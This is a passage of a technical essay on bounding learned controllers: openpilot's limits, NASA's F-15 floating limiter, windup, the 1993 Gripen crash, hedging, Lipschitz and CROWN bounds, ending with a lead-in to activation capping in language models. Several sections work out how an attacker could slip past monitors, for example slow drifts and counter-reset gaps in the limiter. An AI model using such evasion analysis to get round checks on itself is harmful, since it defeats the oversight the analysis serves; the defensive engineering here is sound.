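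So the limit alone doesn't keep the car on the road. It gives the driver time to take over, which the driver must do before the deviation adds up. The blog post says that doing nothing is always a safe option in such a system, but this is true only while an attentive driver is there to act. This is why openpilot monitors the driver's attention, and why the documentation calls alertness necessary but not sufficient.

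openpilot is open-source software, so the owner of a device can also remove its limits. The company responds with rules for modified versions. Anyone who changes the code in opendbc/safety may not use the openpilot trademark and must keep the full set of safety tests passing, and the company bans those who break the rules from its servers. These measures may discourage a careless hobbyist. They put nothing in the way of an attacker who has the device in hand.

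### NASA's floating limiter

In 2006 NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that kept learning in flight. The project, the Intelligent Flight Control System, was meant to help pilots land damaged aircraft. When the aircraft's motion differed from what the pilot had asked for, the network added corrections to the roll, pitch and yaw commands.

Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS* describes a system split between separate computers. The learning program ran on a single processor with no backup, under a less strict software standard. The safety limits ran in the flight control computers, which had four redundant channels and met the strictest standard. A fault in the experimental processor could therefore produce any command, but the command had to pass through the limits in the flight control computers before it could move a control surface.

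The engineers most feared a "hardover", a command that drives a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes the first safeguard they tried, a monitor that compared the aircraft's speed, altitude, angles and accelerations with permitted ranges and returned the aircraft to its conventional control program when any of them went outside. When the engineers inserted a hardover in pitch, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, six times the acceleration of gravity, but the aircraft was already rotating and its momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g. A hardover in roll also produced a response the engineers judged unacceptable, but the monitor never acted because the sideways acceleration stayed below its threshold. The monitor checked a command's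 effects on the aircraft, so it could detect a bad command only when it was too late to prevent those effects.

A tight clamp on the network's commands would have stopped the hardover but made the network useless, because if a tail surface jams, the remaining surfaces have to hold a large correction for the rest of the flight. The engineers needed a limiter that allowed a correction to be large or fast, but not both.

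#### How it moved

The floating limiter surrounds the network's command with a window. Inside the window the command can change as fast as it likes. The window moves to centre itself on the command, but only at a limited speed, the drift rate. If *c* is the centre of the window, *D* its half-width and *R* the drift rate, one can write the rule for each time step of length *h* as

*c*(*t*) = *c*(*t*−1) + max(−*Rh*, min(*u*(*t*) − *c*(*t*−1), *Rh*)),

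*v*(*t*) = *c*(*t*) + max(−*D*, min(*u*(*t*) − *c*(*t*), *D*)).

This combines two of the forms above by capping the deviation from a baseline that is itself a rate-limited copy of the command. The allowed range moves with a slow, lasting correction, but a sudden one reaches the edge of the range, and the output can then grow only at the baseline's drift rate.

Three things could return the aircraft to conventional control:

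- The command stayed at the edge of the window for too long. A counter started when the command reached the edge, and the system disengaged when the counter ran out.
- The command went beyond a fixed outer range. This stopped a slow drift from carrying the window to any value whatever.
- The aircraft left the permitted ranges of the original monitor, which the engineers kept.

The pilot could also disengage the network. As soon as the command reached the edge, the limiter stopped the network's learning. Otherwise, the network would have kept adjusting itself in response to errors that its blocked commands could not correct.

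Larson and colleagues give the constants needed to trace a hardover in pitch. The network's commands are angular accelerations, in degrees per second squared. The window extended 52 to either side, the outer range was 300, and the command could stay at the window's edge for 0.1 seconds. In normal conditions, after the settling-in phase, the window could drift by 90 per second. If the network's command jumps from 0 to 299, just inside the outer range, the limiter at first passes about 52. Over the next 0.1 seconds the edge moves up by 9, so the output reaches about 61, about a fifth of the command, and then the system disengages.

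The drift rate varied. It was only 1 per second when the network had just been engaged and had nothing to correct, much higher for three seconds after the engineers simulated damage, and then a third value. Without the increase, the network's legitimate reaction to the damage would have tripped the limiter. The limit therefore varied with conditions, although the trigger was an event that the test team started, not a sensor reading.

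An earlier design was more elaborate. *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations* (Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues, 2004) considered 36 signals to monitor, half of them tracking errors and half from inside the network. In their simulations none was redundant. For example, the network's output revealed one fault that the sum of its internal weights missed, and the sum revealed another that the output missed. The team still cut the list to six because each additional signal had to be validated. That choice seems right, even though it made detection somewhat slower, because a limiter that nobody can fully test is a poor basis for a guarantee.

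Anyone reusing the design should work from the description, not the formulas in Napolitano and colleagues' report. The formula for the lower bound uses the previous upper bound, apparently by mistake. Even with this corrected, the formulas let each bound move inwards immediately but outwards only at the drift rate. After a quick swing from 0 to +50, with a half-width of 52, the lower bound would be at about −2, so a quick swing back to −50 would be impossible. The later accounts describe a window that allows such swings.

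#### What the tests found

The evidence that the limiter stopped hardovers came from simulation. The engineers ran each test manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting a hardover half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre produced 40 runs. With the floating limiter, the pitch hardover that had reached 10.5 g peaked at about 2.3 g. In another case, with the simulated aircraft already destabilised, the peak was 2.5 g with the limiter. Without it, the peak was 11 g and the load on the forward fuselage would have exceeded twice its design limit. If a simulated hardover took the load above 80 per cent of that limit, the team did not fly that condition unless further runs with recorded pilot inputs brought the load down.

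The limiter was sometimes too strict. Larson and colleagues report that with the most severe simulated damage, it could disengage the network within a few time steps. This happened mostly with scripted stick movements. Using recordings of real pilots, who compensated for the damage as they flew, solved the problem.

In flight tests, Bomben and colleagues found no false alarms during normal piloting and a few disengagements during aggressive flying. Bosworth confirms that very aggressive pilot inputs caused all the safety disengagements. The network therefore never produced a real hardover, so the flights tested whether the limiter interfered with normal operation but not whether it protected the aircraft.

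The NF-15B flight tests also showed that a network can make an aircraft harder to control even when its output stays within a limit. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe formation flights with one tail surface frozen. The network generally improved the pitch response, but for one of the two pilots it introduced a rolling oscillation in which his corrections and the aircraft's response reinforced each other. He twice rated the fine control of roll at 7 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The floating limiter offers little protection against this kind of fault because it is designed to allow fast movement in both directions.

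The weights that the network adjusted were also limited in size. In the formation flights one weight reached its limit, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suspect that a looser limit might have improved pitch control. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that in tests with a destabilised aircraft, the network made the aircraft considerably more stable but never settled. When the pilot repeated a demanding manoeuvre, the weights kept changing, and the same weight reached its limit again. Bosworth warns that the continued adaptation was reducing another safety margin and could eventually have set the aircraft's structure vibrating. These results make it hard to tell whether the limit was too tight or too loose.

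#### Faults and attackers

NASA designed the floating limiter to guard against faults, but a deliberate attacker would look for commands that it lets through. A pitch command that rises by 90 per second stays in the centre of the window, never starts the counter, and reaches the outer range of 300 in 3.3 seconds. At the cautious initial drift rate of 1 per second, the same climb takes five minutes. The hardover tests that Larson and colleagues describe all used sudden commands, so they don't show how the limiter handles a slow one. Against a slow command, the aircraft would have had the original monitor and the pilot.

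The counter also has a gap, because in Napolitano and colleagues' version it resets to zero whenever the command moves away from the edge. With an allowance of 0.1 seconds and the network's time step of 0.0125 seconds, the counter runs out after eight steps. An attacker could hold the command at the edge for seven steps, back off for one and begin again. A token bucket would close this gap, because it counts the total time at the edge and a single good step does not erase that total.

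A system that has to withstand attack should therefore use the outer range from the reachable-set calculation as its limit. The window and the counter can make accidents milder and give earlier warning, but the attacker can plan around both.

NASA considered a limit based directly on the harm. Bomben and colleagues first tried to equip the flight computer with a model that would calculate 45 structural loads from the aircraft's motion and the positions of its controls, but the model needed more memory than the computer had. They later concluded that it would not have been accurate enough anyway, because they had to correct it repeatedly as flight data came in. Each correction on board would have meant changing and retesting the flight software. They instead used the model on the ground to choose safe manoeuvres before a flight and to follow the loads from the control room, so the limiter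 on board could stay simple.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Part of this will become a legal duty for machines sold in the European Union when the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies, from 20 January 2027 according to its corrected text. Annex III, which lists the essential safety requirements, covers control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic", including controllers that continue to learn. These systems must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during the learning phase. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to create a hazard.

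The regulation leaves the method to the manufacturer. A fixed limiter on a separate processor is one fairly direct way to meet the rule on learning, since the controller can keep changing while the limit stays where the risk assessment set it. The limiter alone doesn't satisfy the rule on movement space, because a robot arm with a modest torque limit can still swing into a space where someone is standing. To meet that rule, the manufacturer also needs a reachable-set calculation or something that stops the arm at the boundary, such as a mechanical stop.

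## Keeping the controlled system stable at the limit

A limiter can contribute to an accident even when it works as designed, because once the controller's output reaches a limit, the correction no longer grows with the error. Some systems then recover more slowly, and others cannot recover at all.

### Unstable systems

The stable one-variable tank drifts back towards its target when nobody acts. A balancing robot does the opposite, since the further it leans, the faster it falls. A simple model of such a system is

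d*x*/d*t* = *a* · *x* + *u*, with *a* > 0 and |*u*| ≤ *U*.

Here *x* is the deviation from the target and *a* sets how fast it grows. If *x* is positive, the strongest possible correction is *u* = −*U*. Then *x* changes at the rate *a* · *x* − *U*, which is negative only while *x* is below *U*/*a*. The same limit applies to the size of *x* when it is negative, so the controller can bring the system back only from |*x*| < *U*/*a*.

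With *a* = 0.5 per second and *U* = 1, the boundary is at 2. Full correction returns the system from 1.9 to its target in 6 seconds. If the system starts at 2.1, the same correction leaves it at 4.0 after 6 seconds and near 17 after 10 seconds.

With *U* = 0.5 the attacker can push only half as hard, but the boundary moves in to 1, so a gust that knocks the system to 1.5 is now fatal. The lower limit doesn't buy time for a rescue either. An attacker who starts at the target and pushes steadily moves the system to

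*x*(*t*) = (*U*/*a*) · (e^(*at*) − 1),

which reaches the boundary *U*/*a* when e^(*at*) = 2. The limit *U* cancels out. The system is lost after ln 2/*a* = 1.4 seconds whether the limit is 1 or 0.01. A lower limit only delays the moment at which the deviation reaches some fixed danger further out, and by then the limited actuator can no longer prevent it.

A designer can avoid this by capping only the learned controller's deviation from a trusted baseline. Suppose a small, trusted program computes the baseline as −1.5*x*, and the deviation may be at most 0.3 in either direction. The system then follows d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *v*, with |*v*| ≤ 0.3, which is stable. If it starts at the target, an attacker who controls *v* cannot push it more than 0.3 away. The total command stays below 1.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.75 in magnitude, so the actuator, whose limit is 1, never saturates. If a gust throws the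 system to 1.5, the trusted program can still use the actuator's full force, even while the attacker pushes outwards.

The on-board distance controllers in the simulated rows of vehicles had the same role, and the quality of the trusted program's sensors again limits the protection.

### Integral windup

A stable system can also perform poorly at the limit if its controller has a memory. Many controllers keep a running sum of past errors, called an integral term. Without this term, a controller that opens the valve in proportion to the shortfall leaves the tank slightly low for as long as the town draws more water than usual, because the valve would return to its usual setting if the shortfall disappeared. The integral term corrects this by growing until the shortfall is gone.

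Once the valve reaches its limit, it can't correct the remaining error, so each step adds to the sum without moving the valve. Engineers call this buildup integral windup. When the error changes sign, the controller has to work off the whole sum before its command returns to normal.

An attacker can cause it deliberately. For example, suppose a tank's level rises by exactly the action at each step, and *U* = 1. At each step, the controller adds a tenth of the reported shortfall to a stored sum, then commands half the shortfall plus that sum. The tank starts on target, but for the first five steps the attacker makes the sensor report a level 10 below target. From step 6 the readings are true. A negative shortfall means the tank is too full.

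| Step | Reported shortfall | Stored sum | Command | Action | Level above target | Level with conditional integration | Level with back-calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | −5 | 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | −6 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | −6.9 | 3.21 | −0.24 | −0.24 | 6.66 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | −6.66 | 2.54 | −0.79 | −0.79 | 5.87 | 1 | 1 |
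| 10 | −5.87 | 1.96 | −0.98 | −0.98 | 4.89 | 0.4 | 0 |

Without a remedy, the controller keeps filling an overfull tank for two steps after the attack ends, and the level does not fall back below 5 until step 10, even though the action never exceeds its limit. With ten false readings, the level would be at 10 when the attack ended and would peak at 12.7.

The last two columns show the usual remedies. Conditional integration stops updating the sum while the command is beyond a limit. Most versions still allow updates that bring the command back inside, since otherwise the sum could get stuck. In the example, the sum stays at zero throughout the attack, so the first true reading reverses the valve.

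Back-calculation lets the sum change but subtracts from it a fraction of the excess, the part of the command that the limiter cut off. Here the fraction is 0.2. At step 1 the command of 6 exceeds the limit by 5, so back-calculation subtracts 1 from the sum and returns it to zero. The fraction needs tuning. At 0.2, the level later dips about 0.7 below target before it settles.

Both remedies require the controller to detect when the limiter is active. If the limiter runs on a separate processor, as it should for security, it should send each executed action back to the controller. This need not weaken the protection, as long as the limiter accepts only commands from the controller.

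Both remedies are rules of thumb that have worked well in industry. *Integrator Anti-Windup Design for Servo-Controllers with Position Constraints* (Lavretsky, 2025) derives one from theory by calculating the smallest change to the integrator's input that keeps the command within its limits. Lavretsky simulated an aircraft's pitch control with the elevator, the surface that raises and lowers the nose, limited to 10 degrees either way. Without the remedy, the aircraft followed its commands with a delay he calls totally unacceptable for a real aircraft. Adding the remedy reduced the delay to what it had been without any elevator limit, although the aircraft no longer reached the full commanded angle.

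His proof of stability covers only systems that are stable without control. This restriction is hard to avoid, because at the limit the system moves as it would under a constant input. Changing the controller's internal state can't increase the actuator's force, so anti-windup doesn't help the balancing robot at 2.1.

*Robust Linear Design for Flight Control Systems with Operational Constraints* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2025) extends the approach to limits on an aircraft's motion, such as its roll rate, as well as on its control surfaces. Menner and Lavretsky measured how much extra amplification or delay the control loop could tolerate before becoming unstable. With limits active, their design kept these margins close to those of the aircraft without limits, while controllers that simply clipped the command lost much of theirs. Like Lavretsky's solo study, this one used only simulation.

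### Rate limits and the Gripen

A rate limit causes trouble by adding delay, and the delay grows with the size of the command. Suppose a controller switches its command between +10 and −10 degrees every two seconds, and the control surface can move at 20 degrees per second. After each switch, the surface needs half a second to get back to zero before it starts to push the other way. If the commands swing between +20 and −20 degrees, it needs one second.

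A delayed correction can make an oscillation grow. When an object swings to the right, the controller pushes it left. If the push is delayed by a quarter of a cycle, it is strongest when the object is moving left through the centre, so it speeds the object up. If this adds more energy than friction removes, the next swing is larger. The controller then commands a larger correction, which the rate limit delays even more. A system can therefore be steady in calm conditions but lose control after one large disturbance.

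This happened to a Saab JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, over central Stockholm on 8 August 1993. The Gripen is aerodynamically unstable, so its computers must constantly move the control surfaces to keep it flyable. The pilot's commands go to the same surfaces. Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the official Swedish accident report, reconstructs the crash from the flight recorders.

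The pilot was coming out of a slow left turn at about 270 metres and briefly moved the stick fully to the right to level the wings. A function meant to keep the control surfaces away from their end positions activated and, as a side effect, coupled roll into pitch. The nose did not drop as he had commanded, so he pushed the stick further forward. The aircraft rolled about 20 degrees past level. When he corrected to the left, the surfaces began to move at their maximum rate, and the delay between his stick movements and the aircraft's response grew. An oscillation built up in both roll and pitch.

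He then pulled the stick back sharply. Because of the delay, the stabilising system was pushing in the same direction at that moment, and the nose shot up. The corrections needed to stop it grew faster than the control surfaces could move, then exceeded what they could deliver. The pilot held the stick fully forward to no effect, as in the unstable system beyond *U*/*a*. The aircraft had become uncontrollable within about 2.5 seconds of leaving the turn. He ejected unhurt. About 15 people on the ground reported injuries, most minor.

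The aircraft had a warning for control surfaces moving at their maximum rate. It came on a second after the pilot had pulled back, when he could no longer control the aircraft. The designers had delayed all warnings by about a second to reduce false alarms, without analysing how the delay affected each warning. In an evaluation that spring, pilots had found this warning distracting and had not noticed the aircraft handling any worse, so the evaluators recommended lowering the warning's level or removing it.

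Saab had found in a simulator that pilots could keep control only with very extensive effort once the wing surfaces spent more than about 2 per cent of a task at their maximum rate. That figure may be too optimistic, because in the landings that Statens haverikommission compared, every pilot moved the stick less in the simulator than in the air.

The 1993 aircraft was a production model. The first prototype had crashed on landing in February 1989 with the same pilot on board. The Los Angeles Times' *Prototype Jet's Crash Renews Debate on Sweden Funding Costly Project* reported that the chief investigator saw no sign of pilot error and that attention was on the computerised steering. The 1993 investigators attribute both crashes to deficiencies in the control system, but the sequence described above is from the 1993 crash.

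The Gripen's rate limit came from its hardware, but a limit added for security would cause the same delay, and a lower limit would cause it sooner. The investigators describe the pilot in such an oscillation as just another machine element in the loop, who can end it only by letting go of the stick. A learned controller that reacts to each swing would be in a similar position. An attacker would need only one disturbance large enough to start the oscillation, because the uncompromised controller's own reactions would then sustain it.

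### Training at the limit

The limit also affects the training of a learned controller. Suppose the controller of the water tank proposes +900 litres per second and the limiter executes +165. The score at the end of the day reflects the 165. If the training program attributes that score to the 900, proposals of 165, 900 and nine million all earn the same score, so nothing keeps the proposals near the limit. If the operators later fit a larger valve and raise the limit, the controller may open it much too far. The training program should record the executed action alongside the proposed one, and can subtract points for the gap between them.

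Ending the network in the tanh curve removes the gap but can make the controller slow to recover from its limit. Most training methods adjust a network in proportion to the slope of its output, and the slope of tanh(*z*) is 1 − tanh²(*z*). This slope shrinks from 1 at *z* = 0 to about 0.42 at *z* = 1, 0.01 at *z* = 3 and 0.0002 at *z* = 5, a problem known as a vanishing gradient. An attacker who uses false scores to drive the raw output to 5 leaves the controller at its limit, where genuine scores correct it roughly 5,000 times more slowly than at the centre of the curve. Penalising large raw outputs during training makes this less likely.

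Reaching the limit can also make controllers that keep adapting during operation adapt incorrectly. Many of them compare the real system with a reference model, a simulation of how the system should respond, and adjust a network until the two agree. When an actuator saturates, the real system falls behind the model. The controller then changes the network's weights as if the network's estimate of the system were wrong, although the estimate may have been right. Schwager and Annaswamy suggest that this susceptibility is a major reason why engineers don't use such controllers more widely on systems with several inputs and outputs.

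The simplest remedy is to stop learning at the limit, as NASA's floating limiter did. This resembles conditional integration. But after serious damage, the network may be at the limit, and so not learning, most of the time. Stopping also does not by itself establish that the whole system is stable. Another remedy, training signal hedging, subtracts the estimated effect of saturation from the error before the network is trained on it. Schwager and Annaswamy extended a stability result for this method to systems with several inputs.

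### Pseudo-control hedging

Pseudo-control hedging changes the reference model. Johnson and Kannan, in *Adaptive Flight Control for an Autonomous Unmanned Helicopter* (2002), summarise it as moving the model backwards by an estimate of how far the real system failed to move. The "pseudo-control" is the acceleration the controller commands, as distinct from the actuator position meant to produce it.

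Suppose the reference model calls for an acceleration of 5, but the actuator saturates. The controller calculates from the actuator's actual position that the helicopter should be accelerating at 3. The shortfall of 2 is the hedge, which the controller subtracts from the model's acceleration, leaving 3. If the real helicopter accelerates at 2.8, the remaining difference of 0.2 comes from an error in the controller's approximation of the helicopter's dynamics, which the network is meant to correct. Without the hedge, the difference would have been 2.2, nearly all of it due to the actuator's limit.

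The algebra shows that this works in general. Let *r* be the reference model's acceleration, *p* the ordinary feedback correction and *n* the network's estimate of the model error. The controller asks for *d* = *r* + *p* − *n*. Let *â* be the acceleration it expects from the actual actuator position, and *α* the real acceleration. The hedge is *h* = *d* − *â*, and the gap in speed between the reference model and the helicopter changes at the rate

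(*r* − *h*) − *α* = −*p* + *n* − (*α* − *â*).

The command *d* no longer appears, which leaves only the feedback correction and the difference between the network's estimate and the true model error, *α* − *â*. As Johnson and Kannan point out, learning can therefore continue even when an arbitrary signal has replaced the command. A limiter can replace the command in this way, and so can an attacker on the wire to the actuator.

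The helicopter's controller uses the method in both of its loops. The inner loop, which controls attitude, hedges against the limits of the actuators. The outer loop, which controls the flight path, hedges against the time the inner loop takes to tilt the helicopter, so that the outer loop's network doesn't treat that delay as its own error.

Hedging requires the actuator's actual position, which aircraft often don't measure. *Neural network adaptive control of systems with input saturation* describes estimating the position and letting the adaptation correct for errors in the estimate. That seems adequate for unintentional errors. An attacker who can falsify the reported position is more dangerous, because the calculated hedge will be wrong and the network will learn from the resulting error.

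Hedging also does not enlarge the region from which a system can recover. Johnson and Kannan prove that the tracking error and the network's weights stay bounded, but they show that the helicopter itself stays bounded only by assuming that the hedged reference model does. In the unstable example, a system at 2.1 keeps moving away even under full correction. The hedge moves the reference model along with it, so the error fed to the network can stay close to zero while the system diverges. A monitor that checks only the tracking error would raise no alarm, so it should also check the size of the hedge.

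### Proving stability with the cap built in

A designer can also include the limit from the start and prove that the trained controller stabilises the system despite it. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) do this in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* for a simulated magnetic levitation system, in which an electromagnet holds an iron ball in the air. The system is unstable because the magnet pulls harder as the ball comes closer.

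The researchers first estimated the system's equations from 50 simulated measurements, assuming they already knew which terms the equations might contain. They then trained two small networks together. One is the controller, whose final tanh layer keeps the voltage within 2 of its resting value (about 2.8, given the paper's constants). The other computes a Lyapunov function, which, like the *V* used earlier for the ellipsoid, is zero only at the target. If this function falls along every path the system can take, the system must end up at the target.

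They decided against leaving the voltage free and penalising violations during training, because the penalty would compete with the stability objective and the limit would make the later proof require much more computation.

During training, a search program looked for states in which the Lyapunov function failed to fall, and added them to the training data. The vanishing gradient also hindered this search, so Hu and colleagues supplemented the usual gradient-based method with one that compares many candidate states directly. After training, the solver dReal checked the conditions over a whole region of states, using intervals of values instead of samples. It cannot do this very close to the target, where the function and its rate of change both approach zero, so they used a separate calculation for a small ball around the target.

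The certified region is a box in which the air gap may differ from its target of 7 millimetres by up to 1.5 millimetres either way, and the magnetic flux and the ball's momentum have their own bounds. The Lyapunov function falls everywhere in the box, but a ball that starts near a corner might leave the box before it settles. The theorem therefore guarantees recovery only from a smaller region that lies entirely within the box and is bounded by a surface on which the function is constant. The researchers' numerical check suggests that the controller recovers from a somewhat larger region than the theorem covers.

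The paper's other example, a chaotic set of equations called the Lorenz system, has no limit on the input, so the levitating ball is the only evidence on saturation. The ball system has three state variables and one actuator, and a real magnet might not match the estimated equations. The paper also gives stricter conditions that allow for disturbances in the measurements used to estimate those equations.

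The proof assumes that the controller receives the true state and that its weights do not change. If an attacker falsifies the readings, the voltage stays within its limit but the ball may fall. The proof also no longer applies after further training, so the designer has to repeat the check after each update, before using the new weights.

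## Limiting how strongly an input can move a neural network

The stability proof for the levitating ball assumes true readings. If an attacker can falsify a reading by a small amount, the designer also needs to know how far the network's output can move in response. The sensitivity bound *L*, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant, caps this movement at *L* · *e* for an input change of size *e*. If the output also has a permitted range of width *W*, it can move by at most

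min(*L* · *e*, *W*),

because both bounds hold at once. With *L* = 5 and a range from −1 to 1, an input change of 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.5. A change of 1 could move it by 5 as far as *L* is concerned, but the range is only 2 wide, so the most it can move is 2. The range takes over once *e* exceeds 0.4.

### Building a network with limited gain

A typical layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The constants shift the outputs by the same amount for every input, so they don't affect *L*. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so only the weights can stretch a change in the input. The spectral norm of a table of weights is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change. Multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers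 gives a valid *L* for the whole network, as *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) sets out.

A designer who wants *L* = 5 from a four-layer ReLU network can keep every layer's norm at or below 1.49, since 1.49⁴ is about 4.9. After each training step, the training program measures each layer's norm and scales down the layer's weights if the norm exceeds 1.49. The limit holds whatever scores the training used, so an attacker who falsifies the scores can still teach the network bad behaviour, but cannot make it more sensitive than *L* without also altering the training program.

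The product of the norms is often much higher than the network's true sensitivity because it combines the most that each layer can stretch a change, but the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* warns of this looseness and notes that a bound that only has to hold near one input is often much tighter than one that has to hold everywhere.

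### Computing bounds for a trained network

Designers can also leave the training unchanged and calculate bounds on the trained network's output. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of possible inputs and calculates lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer.

Suppose a network has one input *x*, two neurons and one output *u*:

*h*₁ = max(0, 2*x* − 1), *h*₂ = max(0, *x*), *u* = *h*₁ − *h*₂.

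The true reading is 1 and the attacker can falsify it by up to 0.2, so *x* lies between 0.8 and 1.2.

- 2*x* − 1 lies between 0.6 and 1.4. Both numbers are positive, so ReLU changes nothing and *h*₁ has the same range.
- *h*₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
- *u* is lowest when *h*₁ is lowest and *h*₂ is highest, which gives 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. It is highest in the opposite case, 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6.

No reading in the range can push *u* outside −0.6 to 0.6, but this bound is loose. The calculation combined the lowest *h*₁, which occurs at *x* = 0.8, with the highest *h*₂, which occurs at *x* = 1.2, and *x* cannot take both values at once. Throughout this range *u* = *x* − 1, so the output only varies between −0.2 and 0.2.

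The error grows with depth because every layer discards the connections between its neurons again. For example, a layer might rotate a pair of signals by 45 degrees without changing their combined length. The intervals widen by a factor of 1.41 at each such layer, and after ten layers they are 32 times as wide as at the start. The real signals never spread beyond 1.41 times their original range. (The spectral norm of a rotation is 1, so the product of norms stays exact in this case. Neither method is better for every network.)

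CROWN is a tighter method that keeps track of how neurons depend on the same input. It bounds each neuron's output with two straight-line formulas in terms of the network's input, one never above the output and one never below it, rather than with two numbers. When the formulas for two neurons both contain *x*, the shared part can cancel. In the example, both neurons are active throughout, so the formulas are exact and their difference is (2*x* − 1) − *x* = *x* − 1.

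CROWN needs to approximate ReLU only where its input range includes the bend at 0. If *x* lies between 0.3 and 0.7, 2*x* − 1 runs from −0.4 to 0.4. CROWN bounds *h*₁ from above by the straight line joining its two end points, *x* − 0.3, so *u* is at most (*x* − 0.3) − *x* = −0.3. It can use *h*₁ ≥ 0 as the lower bound, so *u* is at least −*x*, which is at least −0.7.

| Method | Output for *x* from 0.8 to 1.2 | Output for *x* from 0.3 to 0.7 |
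|---|---|---|
| True range | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.5 to −0.3 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.63 to 0.63 | −1.13 to 0.13 |
| Interval bound propagation | −0.6 to 0.6 | −0.7 to 0.1 |
| CROWN | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.7 to −0.3 |

Refined versions of CROWN search for the best lower line. Here the line 0.5 · (2*x* − 1) gives *u* ≥ −0.5, which is exact. Another refinement splits the input range at 0.5, where ReLU bends, and bounds each half separately. A large network has too many bends to split them all, and exact verification is NP-complete, so designers usually have to accept bounds that are somewhat too wide.

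### The cost in performance

*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) tested controllers that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, with a limit on *L* for the whole network. Some of the attackers were trained models, and they altered the controller's inputs to change its actions as much as possible. Controllers with a lower *L* generally lost less performance under attack. Training controllers on the attackers' own noise, a common alternative, worked no better than limiting *L*. But when *L* was too small, the controller became overly cautious. It kept its performance under attack but often did worse without one.

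In the tank example, a controller with *L* = 2 litres per second per centimetre needs a shortfall of more than 80 centimetres before it opens the valve fully. Halving *L* doubles the shortfall needed.

A sensitivity bound that is too tight can make the control task impossible. The unstable system from the previous section moves away from its target at half its deviation per second. If the controller outputs zero at the target and has *L* below 0.5, it can't fully counter this motion, so any deviation grows even without an attacker. Such a system therefore has a minimum *L* as well as a maximum.

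Another approach is to train against attacks of varying strength. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that attacks of one fixed strength are either too destructive to learn from or too mild, and that some make the task unsolvable even for the best possible controller. Its method estimates how critical each situation is and adjusts the attack so that the task remains solvable. Controllers trained this way withstood a wide range of attack strengths and kept their normal performance. This looks like a better tradeoff than a low *L*, but the evidence comes from tests, and a stronger attack than those in training might still succeed, whereas a calculated *L* holds for every attack of the stated size.

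### From one step to a feedback loop

A bound on how far one false reading can move one action is little help in predicting where the system ends up, because each action changes the next reading. Suppose a stable tank's level follows *x*(*t*+1) = 0.9 · *x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*), and an attacker adds 0.01 to every reading. One controller commands −0.5 times the reading, and another, which has learned the wrong sign, commands +0.5 times the reading. Both have *L* = 0.5, and the first false reading changes each command by only 0.005.

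With the correct sign, the level never moves more than 0.0083 from its target. With the wrong sign, each deviation adds to the next, and the level is 10.4 above its target after 20 steps. *L* is the same for both controllers because it measures how much the output changes but not in which direction. A range limit of 0.8 would keep the tank's level below 8 even with the faulty controller.

Control theory has a condition under which a sensitivity bound does carry over to the loop, the small-gain condition. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, use it as their baseline, with an attacker who can falsify the readings at every step for ever, by up to *w* each time. In this tank, actions no larger than *m* keep the level within 10*m*. If the command is at most *L* times the reading, and the reading differs from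 the level by at most *w*, the largest deviation *X* satisfies

*X* ≤ 10 · *L* · (*X* + *w*), so *X* ≤ 10*Lw* / (1 − 10*L*) if 10*L* is less than 1.

The deviation is at most *w* when *L* = 0.05. The condition gives no guarantee when *L* ≥ 0.1, so both the sound controller with *L* = 0.5 and the faulty one fail the condition.

Wang and colleagues see three weaknesses in this approach. Some networks have no finite *L* because their output jumps. For deep networks, the calculated *L* is usually much too high. And even an exact *L* is a poor description of what the network does, which they consider the most important weakness. Their alternative is to use output bounds of the kind that CROWN calculates. For the tank, the designer looks for a reading size *Y* and an action size *A* such that

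- the network never commands more than *A*, in either direction, while the readings stay within *Y*, and
- actions within *A* keep the readings within *Y*, which here means 10*A* + *w* ≤ *Y*.

Suppose *w* is 0.5 and the calculation shows that the network's output is at most 0.3 in size for any reading within 3.5 of the target. Then 10 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 3.5, and both conditions hold. The tank starts on target, so the first reading is within 3.5 and the first action is within 0.3. That keeps the next reading within 3.5, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. The level therefore never moves more than 3 from its target, even if the network switches abruptly between −0.3 and +0.3.

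A range limit *U* is the special case in which the designer knows nothing about the network. Then *A* = *U*, and the deviation stays within 10*U*, as in the calculation from the harm. Knowing the network allows a better guarantee, but that guarantee holds only while the network stays the same and the attacker can falsify readings by at most *w*.

In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, Wang and colleagues' method gave a result five times better than the Lipschitz method. It also covers unstable systems, as well as systems modeled from data if the designer can bound the model's error. They wrote a search program that found damaging sequences of false readings that extensive random simulation had missed.

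### Activation capping in language models

These methods need a measure of how large an input change is, and there is no good one for text. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds one quantity inside the network that indicates how far a language model has moved from its usual role as a helpful assistant.

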